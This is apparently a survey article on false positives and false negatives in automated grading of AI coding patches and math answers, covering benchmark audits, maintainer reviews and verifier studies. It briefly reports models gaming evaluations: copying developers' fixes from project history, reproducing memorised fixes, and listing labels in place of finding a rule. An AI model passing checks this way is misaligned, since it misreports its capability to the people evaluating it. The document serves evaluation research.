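How far scores fall also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 of the Verified tasks, tests by GPT-5 lowered scores by an average of 19.4 points, and tests by GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, lowered them by 15.9. METR has asked project maintainers to judge patches, but none of these studies did. OpenAI's audits found that the original tests also reject some valid patches.

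### Tests that agents write for themselves

Outside a benchmark, a new issue has no reference patch and often no test, so coding agents write their own tests to decide whether a patch works. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how good those tests are. The benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, with 27,749 patches that pass the official tests and 54,830 that fail them. An agent writes tests for each issue, and the benchmark runs them on the original code, the reference patch and all the other patches for that task.

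The table shows average results per task for five of the 12 agents. J is calculated from the first two columns and counts a wrong patch as accepted if the tests gave no clear result.

| Model | Correct patches accepted (TPR) | Wrong patches rejected (TNR) | Youden's J | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 0.46 | 7.9% |
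| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 0.53 | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.6% | 80.2% | 0.21 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 0.51 | 5.5% |

Four of these five agents wrote tests that were better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were slightly better at accepting correct ones. If half of all patches were correct, at most 19% of those that passed GPT-5.6-sol's tests would be wrong, but the tests would also reject half of the correct patches. Claude Opus 5's tests would let through a slightly smaller share of wrong patches and accept two thirds of the correct ones.

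Lu and colleagues rank the agents by the last column, a very strict measure. A task counts only if the tests fail on the original code, pass with the reference patch, and give the right verdict on every other patch (133 on average). GPT-5.6-sol comes first, but its lead over the two newer Claude models could be due to chance. The tasks are also harder than usual, because Lu and colleagues removed issues that a panel of agents could consistently reproduce with a test.

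A test that fails before a fix and passes after it can still give the wrong result on other patches, though many developers would trust it. GPT-5.6-sol's tests met this standard with the reference patch on 59.3% of tasks, but they often accepted wrong patches or rejected correct ones. In one issue, the Caddy web server would not start if its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. The agent's test reproduced the bug and passed with the reference patch. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error if the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch that they accept. Neither requirement is in the issue. On this task, the test accepted 49.1% of the correct patches and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones.

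The case also shows a weakness of the benchmark, which takes the official tests as its ground truth. If those tests accept a wrong patch, an agent whose test rejects it loses credit. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model and manual review to remove tasks whose official tests seemed weak or too specific.

Agents also use their tests to revise their patches, which can make false positives more common. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 449 tasks. At first, 229 of the model's patches passed model-written tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden official tests. After the model revised its patches using the results of the model-written tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of those (25.5%) failed the official ones. Eight more patches passed both sets of tests than before, and 14 more passed only the model-written ones.

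## Repository patches: passing fixes that reviewers reject

Stronger tests still check only what the patched program does when it runs. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into its main code, also read the patch. They may reject a working fix because it is hard to follow or breaks the project's conventions. By their standard, more of the patches that pass the tests are false positives. Tests can also be stricter than maintainers and require details that a good fix doesn't need.

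### METR's maintainer study

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study in March 2026 of the gap between passing tests and passing review. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their projects are three of the 12 in SWE-bench Verified and account for 95 of its 500 tasks.

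METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their state before the fix. It didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

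The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' own fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. Merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below the models' test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it.

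These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. The table's error rates for the benchmark's tests come from these figures and the assumption, also made in METR's main analysis, that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests.

| Standard for a correct patch | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts that pass the tests (FPR) | Wrong share of passing patches |
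|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainers' decisions as given | 23% | 45% | 61% |
| The same, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% | 36% | 42% |

METR describes its adjusted result as showing that roughly half of passing patches are unfit to merge. It uses "false positive rate" to mean a share of the passing patches. The PatchDiff study, which looked only at behaviour, put the share of wrong patches at 11% to 31%, but it covered different agents and more projects.

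### What the human baseline corrects

Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the maintainers as the validator. It assumes that all 47 human patches are mergeable, which makes the maintainers' true positive rate 68%, and that their false positive rate is zero. If they accepted 10% of the unmergeable patches, the mergeable share of passing patches would be about 51% instead of 58%.

The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 15 and 29 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

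Some rejections of human patches may have been right, because a project's standards can rise over the years. But most of the rejected human patches were close to mergeable. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable one. When METR applied that lower bar to the models' patches too, the models' unadjusted scores were still 23.8 points below their test scores.

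The gap also varied between projects. After adjustment, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference could come from the project's standards or from one person's strictness.

### Functional errors and code quality

METR sorted the maintainers' main reasons into these categories, with a remainder that had no documented reason:

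- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't properly resolve the issue, or has bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch resolves the issue but damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, for example, or doesn't follow the project's standards.

The tests are meant to detect only the first two categories of fault. A patch with poor style may do exactly what the issue asks, so it should pass if behaviour is the standard.

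Counting patches rejected only for style as correct would lower the unadjusted false positive rate. If half of the rejected patches were of this kind, the rate would fall from 45% to 29%. METR published the actual split only as a chart for each model. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul notes that maintainers rarely cited breaking other code as the reason for rejection.

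The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

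### Limits of the study

The agents had one attempt each and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors usually revise their patches in response to comments, and the human patches in the baseline had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write mergeable code, and it expects better prompts would fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which came from their own projects.

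There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* refitted the merge rates and found that a flat line predicted left-out models better than METR's rising one (squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129). The post concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five data points are too few to establish either that conclusion or a firm upward trend, and none of them comes from a model released after September 2025.

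METR also converted both scores into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are short.

### A merge is not proof of correctness

METR asked for hypothetical merge decisions. Records of real ones are plentiful, but they are an unreliable guide to whether a patch is correct. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,000 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Some went unmerged because they duplicated other work, added a feature nobody wanted, or never got a reviewer's attention. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and found that 17.3%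 had been inactive for a long time and another 5.9% had been rejected in favor of a different pull request. Counting all of these as wrong patches would exaggerate the false positive rate of any test they had passed.

Maintainers also merge patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches in which agents claimed to make a program faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 14 of the 30, generated tests found a change in behaviour that the description didn't mention. Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the code without the fix, so a reviewer couldn't have used them to check whether the fix worked. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that human reviewers have a false positive rate of zero, at least for claims about speed,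 which are hard to judge by reading the code.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

A bug often has more than one good fix. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that people had judged correct. The code in 45 of them differed from the developers' own patch, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the program. A test written for one fix may fail the others.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked for such tests in the benchmark that OpenAI had itself screened in 2024. The audit covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

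- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a test that is too narrow. The issue asks for diagrams that show the types declared in the code. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test in the file runs.

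The original pull request for one SymPy task fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one, that the function misses the root zero. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum for the whole benchmark. The audit also provides little evidence about false positives. The model o3 would consistently solve a task whose tests accept almost anything, so that task wouldn't be in the sample. The SWE-ABS study, by contrast, examined only passing patches.

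OpenAI's result also bears on METR's assumption that the tests never reject a mergeable patch. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The sample was not random, and one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. If the tests reject many mergeable patches, METR's estimate of the gap is somewhat too high, although correcting for the observed rate hardly changed it.

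Models can pass an over-strict test if they have memorized the developers' fix from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or fixes from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

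### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks from a wider range of projects, and 731 of its tasks are public. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark.

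An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own views, so the two counts are not fully independent.

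Most kinds of fault OpenAI describes lead to false negatives: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit a requirement, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. Tests with low coverage lead to false positives, because an incomplete fix can pass them. The agent review listed low coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30), and the engineers listed it in 9.4% (about 69). This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

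Both figures are probably too low. The filter looked for problems partly in the records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no such record. The audit also counted a task with several faults only under its main one. Scores fell sharply when SWE-ABS tried stronger tests on a sample of these tasks, which suggests that weak tests are more common than the audit found.

The best pass rate is 80.3%, but OpenAI considers only about 70% of the tasks sound, so the best model must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Low coverage explains some of these passes, but not all of them by either review's figures. The rest must have come from guesses at what the tests required or from information about those requirements.

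### Datacurve's audit and its denominators

Datacurve, a startup, audited SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026 when it released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the task. By its judgments, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

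The 8.5% and 24% figures are shares of all attempts, not false positive and false negative rates. VentureBeat gives the overall share of wrong verdicts as 32%, which is about their sum. If they were shares of the wrong and the correct patches respectively, the overall share would lie between them.

The actual rates depend on how many attempts passed. The table assumes that half did.

| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
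|---|---|---|
| Wrong but accepted, share of all attempts | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Correct but rejected, share of all attempts | 24% | 1.1% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 0.6% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 2% |
| Youden's J | 0.39 | 0.97 |

SWE-Bench Pro's false positive rate would be 19% if 40% of attempts passed, and 35% if 60% passed. Both rates are far higher than you would expect from the 8.5% figure.

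The effective sample is also smaller than 900, because all 30 attempts at a task face the same tests. Eight tasks with badly over-strict tests could account for the entire 24%.

The larger problem is that the audit counts the tests as wrong whenever they disagree with the language model. If the tests were perfect and the model misjudged 5% of the patches, the audit would report a 5% error rate for the tests. On DeepSWE, the two disagreed on only 1.4% of attempts, so the model's verdicts can't have been random. But both could make the same mistake, for example by overlooking the same unusual input. The model may also have been less reliable on SWE-Bench Pro, where the task descriptions leave out more of what the tests require.

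Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, since its own benchmark came out ahead. It published the tasks, the agents' attempts and the grading software, so others can repeat the audit. OpenAI's reviews, which involved human engineers, support Datacurve's main finding that over-strict tests are the more common fault in SWE-Bench Pro.

There are also reasons to expect fewer errors from DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are new and no project has ever merged them, and a person wrote each task's checks to test what the program does, regardless of how it is implemented. When Lu and colleagues selected tasks for SWEPATCHTEST, they kept 110 of these 113 but only 342 of the 731 from SWE-Bench Pro. They also removed easy tasks, so test quality explains only part of the difference.

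Datacurve found that agents could also pass SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying the developers' fix, which was in the project history they were given. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the reviewed attempts, and these copies made up about 25% and 18% of their respective passes. Such passes are false positives because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can write the patch itself, though they would be true positives for someone who only wants a working patch. No additional test of the code would catch them, because the copied code is correct.

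### FrontierCode: tests and maintainers' rubrics

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' standard into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote a rubric for each task, listing the criteria a patch should meet.

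| What is checked | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tests run on the patched code. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the patch. |
| Build, style and existing features | The project's own commands must finish without an error. |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code. |
| Scope | Rules limit which files the agent may change and by how much. |
| Code quality | A language model reads the patch and scores it against a written criterion. |

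The maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a patch that fails it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

The requirement for the agent's tests would have caught the useless ones in *Merged, Not Measured*, which passed with or without the fix. Adapting the tests addresses the opposite fault, seen in the pylint task. If a patch gives a function a different name from the one in the test, the language model can update the test instead of failing the patch. But a model that changes too much could make the test accept a real error.

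One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a behavioural test would pass the patch. The maintainers made this a blocker because, if someone later changed where the function prints, the first line of a warning would appear in a different place from the rest. Passing the patch would be a false positive by their standard, though rejecting it is a false negative if only behaviour counts.

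A rubric's author looks for gaps in it by writing a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and trying to get it accepted, and Devin looks for further loopholes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Each author must also write four solutions of different quality, so reviewers can check whether the scores rank them correctly.

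Cognition claims that its benchmark has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. In the same post, it also describes the 81% as a reduction in false positives and false negatives together, compared with "other leading benchmarks". A benchmark could achieve that second reduction mainly by rejecting fewer correct patches. Like Datacurve, Cognition is reporting a figure that favours its own benchmark. Cognition is not releasing the tasks, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison as they can with DeepSWE.

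## Mathematical answers graded against an answer key

Most mathematical questions used to test language models have one final answer, listed in an answer key. The grader, which can be a set of rules or another language model, only has to decide whether the model's answer is equivalent to the one in the key. The two kinds of grader tend to make different mistakes.

### Three responses, two graders

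Suppose the problem is to find the probability of getting exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin, and the answer key is 1/2. One model's response ends with "1/2" in a box, the format that many prompts request. Another ends "So the probability is 0.5." A third sets out its steps in order and looks as professional as the first, but it is wrong. It lists three outcomes (two heads, one of each, two tails), treats them as equally likely and puts 1/3 in a box.

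A rule-based answer checker works in three steps, which Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, sets out:

1. **Extract:** the program finds the final answer in the text, usually by looking for the box.
2. **Normalise:** it removes spaces, dollar signs and other formatting that doesn't affect the value.
3. **Compare:** it tests the result against the key. One common design first compares the two as text, then as numbers within a small tolerance, and finally as algebra, using software that can simplify expressions.

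If the answer key lists 1/2, a boxed answer of 1/2 matches it as text. An answer of 0.5 matches only as a number, so a checker that compares only text would reject it. An answer of 1/3 fails every comparison, however convincing the steps before it are.

Extraction errors can make a checker accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that rule-based methods often take the last number in a response. If the third response had ended "so the answer is 1/3, not 1/2", such a checker would extract 1/2 and accept the response. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

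A model grader gets the key and the answer in a prompt, usually with the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that tells the grader to review the question and key, compare the extracted answer with the key, explain step by step whether they mean the same, and finish with 1 or 0. The prompt also tells the grader not to solve the problem. A competent grader will accept both 1/2 and 0.5 without a rule about decimals.

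A model grader should also reject 1/3, but it may not. If it reads the whole response, it may give too much weight to the tidy argument and too little to the key. One precaution is to hide the reasoning. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a Llama judge that, for this reason, receives only the question, the key and the predicted answer. The same project grades its mathematical tasks with rules.

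### The comparison on MATH-500

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule checker and a model grader on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The rule checker accepted no wrong answers, and the model grader accepted a third of them.

| Grader on MATH-500 | Wrong answers accepted (FPR) | Correct answers rejected (FNR) | Youden's J |
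|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

If half of the answers were correct, 29% of those the model grader accepted would be wrong. The model also rejected more correct answers than the rules did, although people usually use model graders because they are flexible about format.

These rates come from one grader in one set-up. Gupta and Joshi, who quote them in their survey, call the grader an LLM verifier and do not give its name or prompt. Cai and colleagues use a "lightweight" model elsewhere in their paper to recheck answers that the rules have rejected. If the same model produced the 33.6%, the figure is weak evidence of how a large model would perform.

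Model graders do better in other comparisons. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* compared rule-based and model grading with human judgement on 400 responses from four open-weight models. The rules had slightly higher precision, but the model grader recognised more of the correct answers and had a better overall balance of precision and recall.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so it depends on how many of the graded answers were correct to begin with. The model grader in the MATH-500 comparison had a false positive rate of 33.6%, but its precision would be 0.96 if 90% of the answers were correct. The precision of 0.94 to 0.997 that Huang and colleagues found for model graders can therefore be consistent with a high false positive rate. High precision on a strong model's answers is weak evidence that a grader can recognise wrong ones.

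### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. GPT-4o supplied the ground truth by comparing each answer with the key. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples. The checkers' precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematical datasets. The table gives their recall, or true positive rate.

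| Rule checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average, mathematics | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mostly matches text, while the other two can interpret LaTeX, the notation models usually use for formulas. All three do much worse on general science, where answers take more varied forms. Recall also tended to be lower on answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems, which have more complicated answers.

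One rejected answer gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key had the symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from n. The two are identical, and a better program could prove it. Another gave 45° where the key had π/4. These are the same angle, but a checker can match them only if it takes into account that the question is about an angle. A small reasoning model matched them correctly by converting degrees to radians.

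Xin measured false negatives without having anyone label answers. The method is to take an answer from a key, rewrite it in a way that can't change its value, and see whether the checker still accepts it. Any rejection must be a false negative. The audit covered 4,990 answers, 43 kinds of rewriting and four checker configurations, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

The four configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. The two lowest figures come from the same library, Hugging Face's math-verify, with different settings for finding the answer. These two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs graded under both. Two papers could therefore use the same library and report scores that aren't comparable.

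With the default setting, 93.0% of math-verify's failures involved spaces and punctuation rather than mathematics. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Converting between fractions and decimals, such as from 1/2 to 0.5, caused two of the four configurations to reject 25.4% and 19.1% of correct answers.

The configuration that scored 87.3% rejected none of the correct answers it judged. It crashed or returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, including every unreduced fraction. Cai and colleagues use such a fraction as an example of a false negative, where a checker marks 12/36 wrong because the key lists 1/3. Math-verify's default setting accepted all 2,062 of Xin's unreduced fractions, so this error is avoidable.

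Xin's percentages aren't estimates of the share of correct answers a checker rejects in practice, because models don't produce all 43 kinds of rewriting equally often and Xin scored each checker only on the kinds it claims to handle.

*TinyV* (2025) examined real responses that a rule checker had rejected and counted one as correct if two language models agreed that it was. Differences in language, formatting and notation most often caused the checker's errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That is a share of rejected responses, whereas a false negative rate is a share of correct responses. If a checker accepted 700 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the 300 it rejected were also correct, its false negative rate would be 14%.

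### Off-by-one answers

The configuration that never rejected an answer it could judge also accepted some wrong ones. Its numerical comparison allows a relative difference of up to 0.0001:

|answer − key| ÷ |key| ≤ 0.0001

The 0.01% tolerance is meant for rounded decimals, but the program applies it to whole numbers too. It rejects 501 when the key is 500, a difference of 0.2%, but accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000, a difference of exactly 0.01%. If the key were 1,000,000, it would accept any whole number within 100 of the right one.

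Xin tested this with 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. The checker rejected all of them when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate was 16%, but this depends entirely on the share of large keys in the sample. The rate would be zero on a test with small answers and could be near 100% on counting problems with large answers, where off-by-one errors are also common. The other three configurations rejected all 1,287 answers.

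Comparing whole numbers exactly would fix this case, but no single tolerance suits every question. If the key is 1/3, an answer of 0.33 is wrong when the question asks for an exact value but may be acceptable otherwise. *AutoVerifier* (2026) notes more generally that equivalence can depend on assumptions stated in neither the key nor the answer, and that earlier work on model graders left out cases where the acceptable numerical error is ambiguous.

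### Graders that reject too much

Some model graders reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested two reward models, which give each response a numerical score, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The other, based on Llama 3.1, accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%. Their J values are 0.59 and 0.46, respectively.

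Neither reward model had an answer key, so the comparison with MATH-500 is loose. El Mansouri and colleagues also made the wrong responses by changing numbers in correct ones, and such errors may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. The balance between the two error rates also depends on the score a response needs to be accepted. A lower threshold would have let through more correct responses and more wrong ones.

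A grader with an answer key can also be too strict. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recognised only 72% to 78% of correct answers, fewer than any of the three rule checkers did on most of the datasets. They attribute this kind of failure to small models overthinking simple comparisons.

Larger and newer graders seem to do better. *DocScope* (2026) tested several on 150 answers to questions about long documents. All agreed with human labels more than 96% of the time, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, disagreed on four answers. The agreement statistics imply that about half of the answers were wrong, so even if all four disagreements were false positives, the false positive rate would be at most about 6%. However, the sample was small and the questions weren't mathematical.

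### Models trained to compare answers

Several groups have trained small models to compare answers with keys. Huang and colleagues tested some of them on the hardest cases, the answers that Hugging Face's rule checker had not accepted. The figures are averages over the four mathematical datasets.

| Grader | Correct answers recognised | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained for grading | 51% | 16% |
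| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 62% | 27% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 10% |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 86% | 10% |

The two best trained verifiers beat an untrained model with more than twice as many parameters. R1-Distill-Verifier, which Huang and colleagues trained, improved on the small model it started from but still had a high share of wrong acceptances. Across all answers, including the easy ones, general-verifier recognised 96% to 98% of correct answers with a precision of at least 0.98.

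Both trained and untrained graders perform worse on harder material. VerifyBench contains responses from 22 models, and at least two people labelled each response. Its hard subset concentrates on cases where strong models disagreed, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Gupta and Joshi report that general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8. The survey also cites evidence that specialised verifiers still fail to recognise some valid ways of writing an answer.

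*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a strong model-based verifier and reports that the verifier's quality matters more when answers are harder to compare. *AutoVerifier* (2026) instead compares answers using criteria that developers can edit, and uses a model only when those criteria aren't enough to decide. It outperformed earlier verifiers on four benchmarks.

A model grader that is accurate on ordinary answers may still misjudge unusual ones. Huang and colleagues found that some model graders, including trained ones, accept responses with no mathematical content.

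### When the key is wrong

Both kinds of grader treat the answer key as correct. If the key gave 1/3 for the coin question, a rule checker would reject 1/2 and accept the faulty argument. A model grader would probably do the same, since its prompt tells it to compare the answer with the key, not to solve the problem. Ma and colleagues tested judges of tool calls and found that they also tended to follow a stated value even when it was wrong.

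A wrong key causes a false negative whenever a model answers correctly, but it causes a false positive only if the model gives the same wrong answer. That is unlikely if the error is a random typo, but quite possible if the question makes a particular mistake likely or if a similar model wrote the key.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the rejections. Suppose 3 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, and a model answers 95 questions correctly, including those 3. A grader that compared the model's answers with the key perfectly would reject 8, of which 3 are right. A developer who examined the rejections to find the model's weaknesses would be misled by more than a third of them.

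A key can also be incomplete, for example if an equation has two solutions and the key lists only one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad training data. On inspection, 16.4% of them turned out to be correct. They had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

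Even with a correct key and a perfect comparison, checking the final answer doesn't show how a model reached it. A student might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in both numbers and get 1/4, which is correct, even though the same method would wrongly turn 13/36 into 1/6. An answer checker would accept the 1/4, and so would a model grader that sees only the final answer. If the standard is valid reasoning, accepting such an answer is a false positive.

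The risk that a guess will match the answer key is greatest when there are few possible answers. A blind guess has a 1 in 4 chance of being right on a question with four options, but a 1 in 1,000 chance in the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Models can also get right answers without doing the intended task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where a model must find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. Some models instead listed the label of each example, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker accepted these lists because it tests only whether an answer gives the right labels.

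Detecting a correct answer reached through faulty steps requires grading the steps as well as the answer. Answer keys rarely cover the steps, because a problem can have many valid solutions. People can label individual steps as right or wrong, but those labels contain errors. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large public collection of step labels, are wrong.

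## Reasoning graded without an answer key: task difficulty and model capability

A grader with an answer key only has to compare two answers, but a grader without one has to work out for itself whether the proposed solution is right. Its error rates then depend on how hard the problem is, which model wrote the solution and which model grades it. A single figure, such as the 33.6% false positive rate on MATH-500, applies to only one combination of the three.

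### Fifteen models as solvers and graders

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues measured the three effects separately. They had GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters both solve and grade the same problems. The set contained 2,347 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro. Another 901 tested reasoning in ordinary language, such as whether a conclusion follows from a short text. Every problem had a known answer, which the graders did not see.

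The experiment had four steps:

1. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The share of correct attempts is the model's pass rate on that problem.
2. The average pass rate of all 15 models gave the problem's difficulty. A problem at 0.2 is hard and one at 0.9 is easy.
3. The researchers picked eight of each model's 64 responses to a problem, four correct and four wrong where possible.
4. Every model graded the responses of all 15 models, including its own. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

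Zhou and colleagues then calculated the TPR from the correct responses and the true negative rate (TNR, one minus the false positive rate) from the wrong ones.

### Hard problems and rejected correct answers

The TPR rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest in all three subjects. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o, for example, rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. The TNR did not rise or fall steadily with difficulty.

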